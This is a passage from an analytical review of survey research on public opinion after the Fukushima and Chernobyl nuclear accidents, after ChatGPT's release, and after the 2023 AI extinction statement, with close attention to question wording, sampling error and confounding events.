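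Environmental concern did not change, which suggests that the people interviewed later were not simply more anxious about everything or greener in their politics. But countries carried out their interviews at different times, so the 9-point difference may partly reflect which countries were surveyed before and after 11 March. Comparing responses within each country would avoid this problem. Perceived danger did not decline in the months of interviews that followed the accident.

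In *Environmental Attitudes before and after Fukushima*, Vogl, Farys and Seiler (2014) used the same survey to examine whose attitudes changed most. They found that the accident influenced young people more than older ones, that men and women reacted alike, and that the pattern differed between countries. The finding on age is uncertain because the international poll discussed below found larger changes among older people.

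A German study has the best design of any described in this section. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*, used a long-running panel that interviews the same people every year. About half of the 2011 interviews took place before the accident and half after. People interviewed late may differ from those interviewed early, as Muñoz and colleagues warned, but the panel had also recorded what both groups said in earlier years. That allowed a difference-in-differences estimate:

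(late group in 2011 − late group in earlier years) − (early group in 2011 − early group in earlier years)

Goebel and colleagues found that the accident increased environmental concern by about 20 per cent. Since roughly 30 per cent of Germans normally counted as concerned, this probably means a rise of about 6 percentage points. More people also described themselves as very unwilling to take risks, but life satisfaction did not change significantly.

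This result appears to conflict with the 32-country survey, in which environmental concern stayed flat. The German question was about how concerned people were. The international index combined nine items, some of them about what people were willing to do, so it may be less sensitive to a single week's news. Germans may also have reacted more strongly than most. Three days after the accident, 70 per cent of them thought something similar could happen in Germany, and 71 per cent wanted to abandon nuclear power completely, up from 62 per cent the previous August.

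German concern then fell by about as much as it had risen, after the government proposed a law to close all the country's reactors. Goebel and colleagues think the law reassured people, and they found the largest declines among women, supporters of the Green Party and people living near the oldest reactors. If so, concern faded because the government acted on it, a cause that psychological accounts of decay leave out. But concern might have faded by summer anyway, so they looked at the same panel after Chernobyl, when no such law followed. This single comparison between two very different accidents makes their explanation plausible but does not establish it.

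### Distance and national circumstances

The widest evidence on Fukushima comes from a poll that WIN-Gallup International conducted in 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April 2011. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed the answers of 23,331 people in 41 of those countries. Support for nuclear energy fell from 51 per cent before the accident to 46.5 per cent after it. It fell by 19 points in Iraq, 15 in Bangladesh and 14 in China, but only 1 in Colombia and not at all in Spain.

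The "before" figures come from people's memories. Interviewers asked what respondents now thought of nuclear energy, then whether they had heard about the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and finally what they had thought of nuclear energy before the earthquake. Latré and colleagues expected this order to exaggerate the change, because it reminded people of the accident before asking them to recall their earlier views. Bauer and colleagues say that respondents did overstate how much their views had changed.

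Their own figures do not obviously support that claim. In ordinary polls from before and after the accident, they found a median fall of 16.5 points across 32 countries, far more than the 4.5 points in the recall poll. The comparison is rough because the countries and questions were different, but people who had turned against nuclear power may have made the opposite error and forgotten that they used to support it. Other memory research cited by Latré and colleagues has found this error more often. Verplanken's Dutch panel suggests at least that such memories are unreliable.

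Studies disagree about how distance from the accident affected support for nuclear power. Kim, Kim and Kim concluded in 2013, from the WIN-Gallup poll, that support had fallen more in countries farther from Japan. Latré and colleagues analyzed the same poll with a statistical model that separates differences between people from differences between countries, and found that support had fallen more in countries closer to Japan. When they left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, distance no longer had a significant effect. Bauer and colleagues, who used ordinary polls and excluded Japan, also found no significant effect.

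The effect in the second analysis therefore came from a few Asian countries that shared more than proximity to Fukushima. Support there had been very high, at 84 per cent in China and 87 per cent in South Korea, so it could fall a long way. Both countries were building reactors, and some places in the region faced their own earthquake or tsunami risks. With so few countries, we cannot separate the effect of distance from the effects of these other circumstances.

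Latré and colleagues found that neither a country's existing dependence on nuclear energy nor press freedom on its own made a significant difference to the fall in support. Support fell more where new reactors were under construction, perhaps because the public was already arguing about nuclear energy there, but this result disappeared when China and Russia were excluded. The press-freedom finding is weak evidence about coverage, since a free press can report a distant accident prominently or hardly at all. A better test would measure what people in each country read and watched.

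National circumstances were better at predicting the level of support for nuclear power. Support was higher in countries that produced nuclear energy, both before and after the accident. But people can support nuclear power without thinking it safe. Wiegman and colleagues surveyed scientists and social scientists in France, which got more than 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, and in the Netherlands, which got about 2 per cent. The French respondents saw both greater risks and greater benefits. Women made up about half of the French sample and a fifth of the Dutch one, which may explain part of the difference in perceived risk, since surveys usually find women more worried about nuclear power.

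### Support over four decades

Bauer and colleagues assembled polls from 60 countries between 1977 and 2016, which allows a comparison of all three accidents. They measured support as a share of those with an opinion:

acceptance = % in favour ÷ (% in favour + % opposed)

If 40 per cent are in favour, 40 per cent opposed and 20 per cent undecided, acceptance is 0.5. The median change from the year before each accident to the year after it was:

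| Accident | Change in acceptance | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | −0.109 | 11 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | −0.333 | 17 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | −0.165 | 32 |

The changes in acceptance rank in the same order as the seriousness of the accidents, but their exact sizes are doubtful. The database combines questions about nuclear energy in general, about new reactors, and about plants in the respondent's own area, which people favour least. If pollsters asked about nuclear energy in general one year and about building new plants the next, acceptance would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. In Lithuania, net support fell from plus 19 points before Fukushima to minus 80 after it. Much of that swing is more likely to come from different questions or samples than from a nearly complete reversal of opinion.

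Bauer and colleagues followed 23 countries over time, adjusted for other differences, and estimated a smaller effect of Fukushima, at 9 or 10 points. That is still large, given that average acceptance had moved by less than 1 point a year between 2008 and 2010.

Acceptance of nuclear power fell from the 1970s to the late 1980s, recovered until about 2010 and declined again after Fukushima. The recovery after Chernobyl took about two decades, whereas *The Day After* kept people thinking about nuclear war for only a few weeks. The recovery also varied by country. Acceptance rose steadily in Britain and Sweden from 1996, rose only late in the period in France and Germany, and hardly changed in Denmark and Finland.

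Forgetting is only one possible reason for the recovery. From the mid-1990s, governments and the industry increasingly presented nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. Younger adults who could not remember 1986 also replaced older ones who could, and the Levada Center suggested a similar explanation for why Russians had become less afraid of another Chernobyl. National averages cannot show how much each factor contributed.

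Some effects of Chernobyl may have outlasted the recovery. In the 11 countries with suitable polls from both periods, the fall in acceptance after Chernobyl correlated at 0.84 with the fall after Fukushima, 25 years later. Italy had the largest fall both times, although support there had risen strongly in between. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to "cultural memory", meaning the images and stories through which a society interprets a new accident. The correlation rests on very few countries, and it could also arise if opinion about nuclear power changes more easily in some countries than in others. Reactions to Three Mile Island are partial evidence against that alternative. If some countries always reacted strongly, their responses in 1979 should resemble their responses in 1986, but the correlation across 11 countries was only 0.08.

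## Surveys before and after the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but people encountered it over many months, as friends tried it, newspapers wrote about it and OpenAI released better versions. Most people hear of a reactor accident within days. Pollsters can easily define the period before ChatGPT's release, but the period after is difficult to define because other news about AI had arrived by the time most of the public had heard of the chatbot.

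### Six polls on concern and excitement

The longest run of comparable answers comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the results, from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026):

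| Dates of poll | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's second poll began 12 days after the release, and concern was roughly the same as a year earlier. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT had no effect on concern, because many Americans had probably not heard of it yet. Pew had also changed the question, which in 2021 began by explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech. The change could have hidden a small early reaction.

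The 14-point rise came between the second and third polls, which used identical wording. Pew interviewed 11,201 people for the third, so a rise of that size cannot be sampling error. The share has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. The 2025 poll had 5,023 respondents (Pew Research Center, 2025) and the 2026 poll had 3,488, so chance alone could produce a 2-point difference between them. The average may not have changed at all in three years.

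Greater awareness of AI does not explain the rise by itself. In August 2023, 33 per cent of Americans had heard a lot about AI, 7 points more than in December, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. In December, people who had heard a lot were less concerned than people who had heard a little, by 31 per cent to 39. Suppose that 7 per cent of adults had moved from the second group to the first and that concern within each group had stayed the same. The national figure would then have changed by

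0.07 × (31 − 39) = −0.56 points

Concern rose to 47 per cent among people who had heard a lot and to 58 per cent among those who had heard a little. The groups did not contain the same people each time, so these figures cannot show whether well-informed people changed their minds or newly informed people joined the groups with more negative views.

### Too many events in eight months

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The extinction statement followed on 30 May. All three fell between Pew's second and third polls, so the 14-point change reflects the combined effect of these events, the spread of ChatGPT and everything else people heard about AI that spring.

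Dividing the 14 points among the events may be impossible even in principle. Suppose ChatGPT alone would have raised concern by 4 points, and the warnings alone would have had no effect because nobody would have paid attention. Together they raise it by 14, because people who have tried a chatbot take the warnings seriously. The effect of the warnings is then 10 points if measured with ChatGPT released and zero if measured without it, and both figures are correct.

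An American survey narrows the dates a little. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, questioned 1,232 adults in November and December 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 in April and May 2023. They asked whether robots or AIs "may be harmful" to various people:

| May be harmful to | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |
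| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |

All three increases were statistically significant. The second round ended in May, so the extinction statement, published on the 30th, can have had little effect on them. If perceived threat followed the same path as the concern Pew measured, most of the rise came after mid-December 2022, which points to the spread of ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the pause letter as the cause. That assumption is quite uncertain because the survey was mainly about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, and in June 2022 a Google engineer had made worldwide news by arguing that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

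Policy preferences moved less. Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 57.7 to 61.5 per cent, but the increase was no longer significant, by a narrow margin, after Anthis and colleagues adjusted for the number of questions they tested. Support for measures to protect sentient AI did not change significantly. In 2023, 63 per cent favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans, but the question was not asked in other years, so the survey cannot show whether support changed.

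A further survey, run from May to July 2023 with a third sample, found 69.5 per cent support for the ban on sentient AI. This was 8 points above the April–May figure, a rise about twice the change over the preceding year and a half. The extinction statement came out during this period and may have contributed. But the new questionnaire also focused more on risks to humans, which could have made respondents more cautious. Comparing 57.7 per cent in 2021 with 69.5 per cent in 2023 would therefore exaggerate the growth in support for a ban.

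### Different ages, different paths

Pew's steady average since 2023 conceals large movements in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
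| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Among people aged 50 to 64, concern rose by 16 points and then fell by 12, the kind of decline that Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. Among people under 30, it levelled off for a year and then rose to a new high. Only the oldest group and, roughly, those aged 30 to 49 followed the national average. Figures for the age groups are less precise because the samples are smaller, but the decline among people aged 50 to 64 appears in three successive polls.

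The later rise among young adults is very unlikely to be a delayed response to the release of ChatGPT. Expected job losses are a more likely cause. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Concern rose over the same period, though McClain and Park's figures do not show that this expectation caused the concern.

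AI companies have kept releasing products and attracting news coverage, which complicates the claim that the reaction of 2023 has lasted. Researchers can watch the effect of a television film fade after it ends, but each poll since 2023 has measured what remains of the first reaction together with responses to later events. The average of 52 per cent in 2026 partly reflects worries that people did not have in 2023.

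Another American series was less stable. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40 per cent of adults thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. The share fell to 31 per cent by 2025, while Pew found almost no change over the same two years, and returned to 39 per cent in 2026. The two surveys asked different questions. In 2026, 52 per cent of Gallup's respondents thought AI's harms and benefits were about equal, and someone with that view could still feel uneasy about AI in daily life. Gallup's figures begin in 2023, so they cannot show whether the share had risen to reach 40 per cent.

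The two pollsters found similar results among young adults. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026.

### A Dutch panel and its newspapers

Annual polls are too far apart to reveal what happened within 2023. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, interviewed the same Dutch adults several times that year. They were looking for a moral panic, a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rated whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7), and whether it would have no effect on society (1) or a large one (7):

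| 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Worse or better | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 3.58 | 4.83 |
| March–April | 73% | 3.32 | 5.17 |
| July–August | 84% | 3.54 | 5.09 |
| September–October | 88% | 3.59 | 5.11 |

Awareness of ChatGPT spread very quickly. The survey itself may have caused some of the increase, because people who learn of a product from one questionnaire will recognise it in the next. Dubèl and colleagues also removed anyone who said they had heard of ChatGPT and later said they had not, so measured awareness could not fall.

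Opinion of ChatGPT's effect on society was mildly negative throughout and ended the year where it had started. The average fell by 0.26 points in March–April, more than three times the standard error by a rough calculation from the published figures, but had recovered by the summer. GPT-4 and the pause letter, both released in March, may have caused the dip. However, people who had only just heard of ChatGPT were also joining the group who answered the question, and they may have been more sceptical than those who knew of it early.

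Dubèl and colleagues do not discuss this dip. Their statistical models predict each answer partly from the same person's previous answer, so the first survey serves only as a starting point, and the estimated trend appears to begin at the low in March–April. They report that views became slightly more positive over time, which is correct from the spring onwards but is largely a recovery from that low. The later starting point also affects their finding that people came to expect a smaller effect on society, since the average expected effect had jumped before the trend began.

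They also tested whether the news shaped opinion. They collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT, had a computer model classify each sentence about it as negative, neutral or positive, and estimated what every respondent was likely to have read. For each news outlet they multiplied three numbers, then added up the results:

exposure = sum of (days a week the person uses the outlet × its number of ChatGPT articles × their average tone)

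A simpler measure of exposure to coverage, which ignored its tone, predicted who would learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not heard of it, a predicted 54 per cent of those with fairly high exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45 per cent of those with fairly low exposure. But the tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse.

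This result fits the agenda-setting research, in which coverage influences which topics people think about more readily than their opinions on those topics. It is weaker evidence against media influence than it first appears. The exposure scores come from people's own reports of their usual reading habits in a single earlier survey, and errors in such reports tend to make real effects look smaller. The scores also miss indirect exposure. The share of negative sentences in the articles fell during the year, so the panel could not show how a wave of frightening coverage would have affected people.

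### People who tried the chatbot

The best evidence on using ChatGPT, rather than hearing about it, comes from Denmark. Researchers there asked 5,899 people in spring 2022, and again in 2024, whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. By the second survey, 1,195 of them had tried ChatGPT.

The earlier answers show strong selective exposure. Of the people who later tried the chatbot, 62 per cent had already thought in 2022 that the benefits were greater, compared with 35 per cent of those who did not.

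The researchers therefore compared users and non-users who had given the same answer in 2022. Among those who had been unsure, 65 of the 226 users (29 per cent) came to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 272 of the 2,010 non-users (14 per cent). The difference remained after adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes. When the sample was not weighted to make it more representative, users who had been unsure were also more likely than unsure non-users to decide that the risks were greater. Trying a chatbot may help people make up their minds in either direction, but curious people may also be more likely both to try new software and to form opinions about it.

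Across the whole sample, the share of respondents who saw mainly benefits fell from 40 to 35 per cent, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent. The shift was smaller among ChatGPT users than among non-users. Four out of five respondents had never tried ChatGPT, so most of the change must have come from other sources, such as the news, conversation or experience of other AI products. Indirect exposure is therefore at least as important here as it was for *The Day After*.

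The respondents were not typical of Danes, since about half had diabetes, because the survey began as a study of that disease, and their average age was about 65. Only 14 per cent of those originally invited had agreed to take part in further research.

### What the Swiss would let AI decide

In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Switzerland about AI in practical decisions, with 1,514 respondents in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They call this a two-wave survey, but they compared the rounds as separate samples and do not report following individuals, so the study is best treated as a repeated cross-section.

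Respondents judged seven decisions that an AI system might make: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing an illness, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the results were as follows:

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI "rather not acceptable" | 23.4% | 22.0% |
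| AI "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The first two rows add up to 47.3 per cent rejection in 2022 and 52.1 per cent in 2023, a rise of about 5 points. Much of the change was therefore in how strongly people objected. Most respondents in both years wanted humans and AI to share the work in some form.

The decline differed between groups. On a five-point scale, acceptance of AI for medical diagnosis fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with the least education, but only from 2.97 to 2.92 among university graduates. It also fell more among women than among men. The share of French speakers who wanted only humans to decide about ending therapy rose from 30 to 56 per cent, while among German speakers it rose from 28 to 32 per cent. Baumann and colleagues suggest that news in the two languages presented AI differently, but they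 did not analyse its content.

By the second round, 96 per cent of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45 per cent had tried it. If its release caused the change, people must have applied their impression of a chatbot to very different kinds of AI, such as those used in setting insurance premiums or deciding parole. That is plausible, because headlines call all of these "AI", and Swiss coverage of AI had grown sharply. But the surveys were 17 months apart and had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events in the period.

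### Why the results differ

A 2025 review found mixed evidence on whether opinion of AI was becoming more positive or more negative, and a shortage of good tracking studies. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, add that results depend heavily on question wording, sampling and timing. The five studies with repeated measurements differ in all three respects:

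| Study | Country | First and last measurement | Subject | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | United States | November 2021, June 2026 | Feelings about AI in daily life | More negative |
| Anthis and colleagues | United States | Late 2021, spring 2023 | Possible harm from AI | More negative |
| Baumann and colleagues | Switzerland | Early 2022, summer 2023 | AI making decisions | More negative |
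| Danish health survey | Denmark | Spring 2022, 2024 | AI in healthcare | More negative |
| Dubèl and colleagues | Netherlands | Early 2023, autumn 2023 | ChatGPT's effect on society | Little net change |

All four studies that began before the release found opinion becoming more negative. The Dutch study did not, but it began two months after the release, so its starting figures would already have included any shift in that time. This is probably not the main reason its result differs, since American opinion had not moved by mid-December and much of the rise Pew found must have come during the months that the Dutch panel covered.

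The wording of the questions probably matters more. The Dutch respondents were judging one product, and a person can find ChatGPT harmless or useful and still become more uneasy about AI as a whole. Views also vary by use within a single survey. In August 2023, when 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, Pew Research Center found that 49 per cent thought it did more to help than to hurt people looking for products and services online, while 15 per cent thought the reverse. On keeping personal information private, 10 per cent thought it helped more and 53 per cent thought it hurt more.

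The survey's subject may also explain why so few Danes saw mainly risks. They were considering medical care, and many had a long-term illness that better care would help. The share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent, but that rise of 3.4 points is far smaller than the 14-point rise in Pew's polls.

National differences could account for some of the rest. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it. But concern can start low in a country and still change a great deal. None of the five studies used the same question in several countries both before and after the release, so the effects of country and question are hard to separate.

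### Unease and fear of catastrophe

Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement about AI. Someone who was equally concerned and excited in 2022 and has since become bored with AI would now count as more concerned than excited without being any more worried. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the "equally" group shrank by 10 points and the "more excited" group by 5. Those changes could reflect growing concern, fading excitement or both. The question also doesn't distinguish mild irritation from dread.

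The phrase "daily life" is more likely to bring to mind customer service or homework than the end of humanity. In the Swiss study, Baumann and colleagues told respondents to disregard "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films, and acceptance still fell. This suggests that opinion can worsen without any thought of catastrophe, though the researchers concede that some respondents may have had such systems in mind anyway.

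Pew has also asked Americans to explain their views in their own words. In 2025, 57 per cent rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* lists the main reasons that these people gave:

| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share of those who did |
|---|---|
| Loss of human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Harm to accurate information | 18% |
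| Difficulty of controlling AI | 17% |
| Crime and other misuse | 11% |

The third reason is the closest to the concern behind the extinction statement. About 10 per cent of all adults gave it (17 per cent of 57 per cent). Some of them, such as the man in his sixties who wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI, were thinking of something less drastic. Other respondents may fear extinction but have given a different reason, because Pew asked only for the main one. Polls that ask about extinction directly give much higher figures, because it is easier to agree that a danger worries you than to think of it unprompted.

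## Polls on human extinction before and after the 2023 statement

The 2023 extinction statement was a single sentence. It compared the danger that AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear war and pandemics, and called on the world to give reducing that danger the same priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gave no argument and proposed no policy, so readers could mainly learn from it that these people took the danger seriously.

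A large American poll about AI and extinction, taken about eight weeks before the statement, provides a baseline. By then ChatGPT had been available for four months and the Future of Life Institute had just published its letter calling for a pause, so the baseline includes any alarm they had already caused.

### April and November 2023

On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about AI causing "the end of the human race". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, 46 per cent in all. YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, almost six months after the statement. This time 18 per cent were very concerned and 25 per cent somewhat concerned, 43 per cent in all. The standard error of the difference is

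√[(0.46 × 0.54)/20,810 + (0.43 × 0.57)/1,989] ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

Nearly all of this comes from the smaller November poll. The 95 per cent range for the change is a fall of 0.7 to 5.3 points. YouGov also weights its answers to make the sample resemble the population, which adds uncertainty. If weighting increased the variance by half, the range would be a fall of 0.2 to 5.8 points. Either way, a lasting rise in the share of concerned Americans is very unlikely.

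The share who were not at all concerned changed the most, rising from 17 to 23 per cent. That is far more than sampling error would explain. Months of news about AI may have given some people reasons to dismiss the danger.

The statement could still have had a lasting effect. YouGov took its first poll 12 days after the pause letter, when concern may have been unusually high. If concern would have fallen to 38 per cent by November without the statement, the statement could have kept it 5 points higher.

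The two polls could also have missed a brief rise. After *The Day After*, people thought more about nuclear war for several weeks. If concern about AI had risen by 10 points in the first week of June 2023 and faded by August, neither the April poll nor the November poll would have detected it.

### The first days of June

One organisation did poll Americans in that first week. Rethink Priorities (2023), a non-profit research group, surveyed 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June, three to four days after the statement. Rethink Priorities had surveyed 2,444 in mid-April. Both times it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI:

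| Answer | Mid-April | 2–3 June |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little or not at all, combined | 72% | 68% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |

Rethink Priorities summarised the overall change by estimating the chance that a randomly chosen person from June would be more worried than one from April, counting ties as half. A result of 50 per cent would mean no change. The estimate was 52 per cent, with a margin of error that included 50 per cent.

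The 4-point fall in the share who worried little or not at all would be statistically significant if the polls had used simple random samples. But Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific and used a statistical model to estimate what the whole population thought, so the uncertainty is larger. A small rise in worry is plausible, but the statement may not have caused it, because it was only one of many AI stories in the six or seven weeks between the polls.

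These results make a large jump in everyday worry unlikely. They are weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because someone can believe AI may end humanity without worrying about it day to day. Rethink Priorities asked about the chance of extinction in both surveys, but used verbal categories in April and percentages in June, so the answers cannot show whether estimates changed.

### Who agreed with the statement, and why others did not

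In the June survey, 59 per cent agreed with the statement, 26 per cent disagreed and 12 per cent were neutral. When Rethink Priorities asked about support instead of agreement, 58 per cent supported it and 22 per cent opposed it. At the Harvard book talk in 2026, 93 per cent of the audience agreed before hearing the speaker, which shows how unusual that audience was.

Many of the 59 per cent who agreed with the statement may have held that view for years before it was published on 30 May, so their agreement is not evidence that it persuaded anyone. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who endorsed the statement might not support the policies needed to act on it.

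In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked a new sample to explain their answers (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety). This time 31.2 per cent disagreed with the statement. The table shows each reason they gave as a share of those who disagreed and, multiplied by 0.312, as a share of everyone surveyed. Some people gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Of those who disagreed | Of everyone |
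|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | 11.2% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7.3% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Many of the people in the first row objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone with this view could still want governments to reduce the risk from AI. Moss and Sleegers suggest that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, although their data cannot show whether the comparison made anyone less concerned.

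Respondents who said AI was not yet a threat often seemed to think this settled the matter. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take dictation. The signatories were worried about future systems, so these respondents were partly answering a different question. They may also have assumed there would be time to act later, which would be a real disagreement with the signatories.

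Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement with the statement among people aged 18 to 24. Yet in a YouGov poll that April, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 or over. The statement's comparison of AI with other dangers may also explain this result, since young people can be more afraid of AI and still object to ranking it beside those dangers. Moss and Sleegers found that 43.3 per cent of younger people who disagreed thought other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8 per cent of older ones. Climate change came up particularly often.

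### How the question changes the answer

In YouGov's poll of 3 April, the extinction question came third. The first question was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the second quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics pointed out that these questions might have frightened people, YouGov tried a different questionnaire on 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. It moved the pause question to the end, dropped the one about intelligence and asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which ten per cent did.

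The share who were concerned was again 46 per cent. This makes it less likely that question order inflated the first result, and makes the comparison with November more trustworthy. But YouGov changed several things at once, and the effects of some changes could have cancelled each other out.

YouGov also asked about eight other possible causes of human extinction. Two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53 per cent about a pandemic, 52 per cent about climate change, 37 per cent about an asteroid and 25 per cent about an alien invasion. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, only 43 per cent were concerned. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending. Naming a danger seems to make people more likely to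 say they are concerned about it, so some of the 46 per cent probably reflects the wording of the question.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. As Rethink Priorities noted, people may take it to mean how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Asking about likelihood removes this ambiguity but introduces another, because the answer depends on the period people have in mind. The following results all come from April to early June 2023:

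| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | Chance that AI will end the human race, with no time limit | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Chance of extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Chance of extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI; 42% chose nuclear war |
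| Rethink Priorities, June | Percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Average 26%; median 15% |

A journalist could use this table to report that nearly half of Americans expected AI to end humanity, or that hardly any did. The average estimate of 26 per cent is also misleading, because a minority of very high estimates pulled it up, and the most common answer was around 1 per cent.

Offering percentages instead of words made a particularly large difference. According to Rethink Priorities, 66 per cent chose "not at all likely" in April, but only 13 per cent put the chance at exactly zero in June. Many people would presumably call a 1 per cent chance "not at all likely", although most of the signatories would consider that risk far too high.

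How a poll describes AI can matter as much. In January 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9 per cent of Americans expected more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities used a different description and more answer options, and 48 per cent expected more good than harm. The surveys used different samples, but the questionnaires must account for much of a gap this large.

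Wording does not always matter. In its second April poll, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support for a pause was 57 per cent with no arguments, 61 per cent with the letter's warning and 60 per cent with arguments from both sides. About 330 people answered each version, so differences of less than 7 points could be due to chance. In the 3 April poll, support had been 69 per cent with the letter's warning. Support may have fallen as the letter left the news, but the second poll also asked the question at a different point in the survey and included only citizens.

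### Concern falls and recovers

YouGov has continued to ask its extinction question. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) those for 2025:

| Date of poll | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not stated | 37% |
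| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The fall of 7 points between the November polls is nearly four times its standard error, so it is probably real. It looks like the decline stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, as it came two years after the release of ChatGPT. But concern had returned to its November 2023 level by the middle of 2025, and no single film, accident or statement obviously explains the recovery. Opinion of AI was worsening more generally. The share of Americans who expected its effects on society to be negative rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025.

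On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Pollsters do not appear to have asked Americans the same extinction question shortly before and after it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53 per cent of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. That is 9 points higher than in April 2023, but YouGov's earlier question was about the end of the human race and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. The change in the questionnaire could account for much of the difference.

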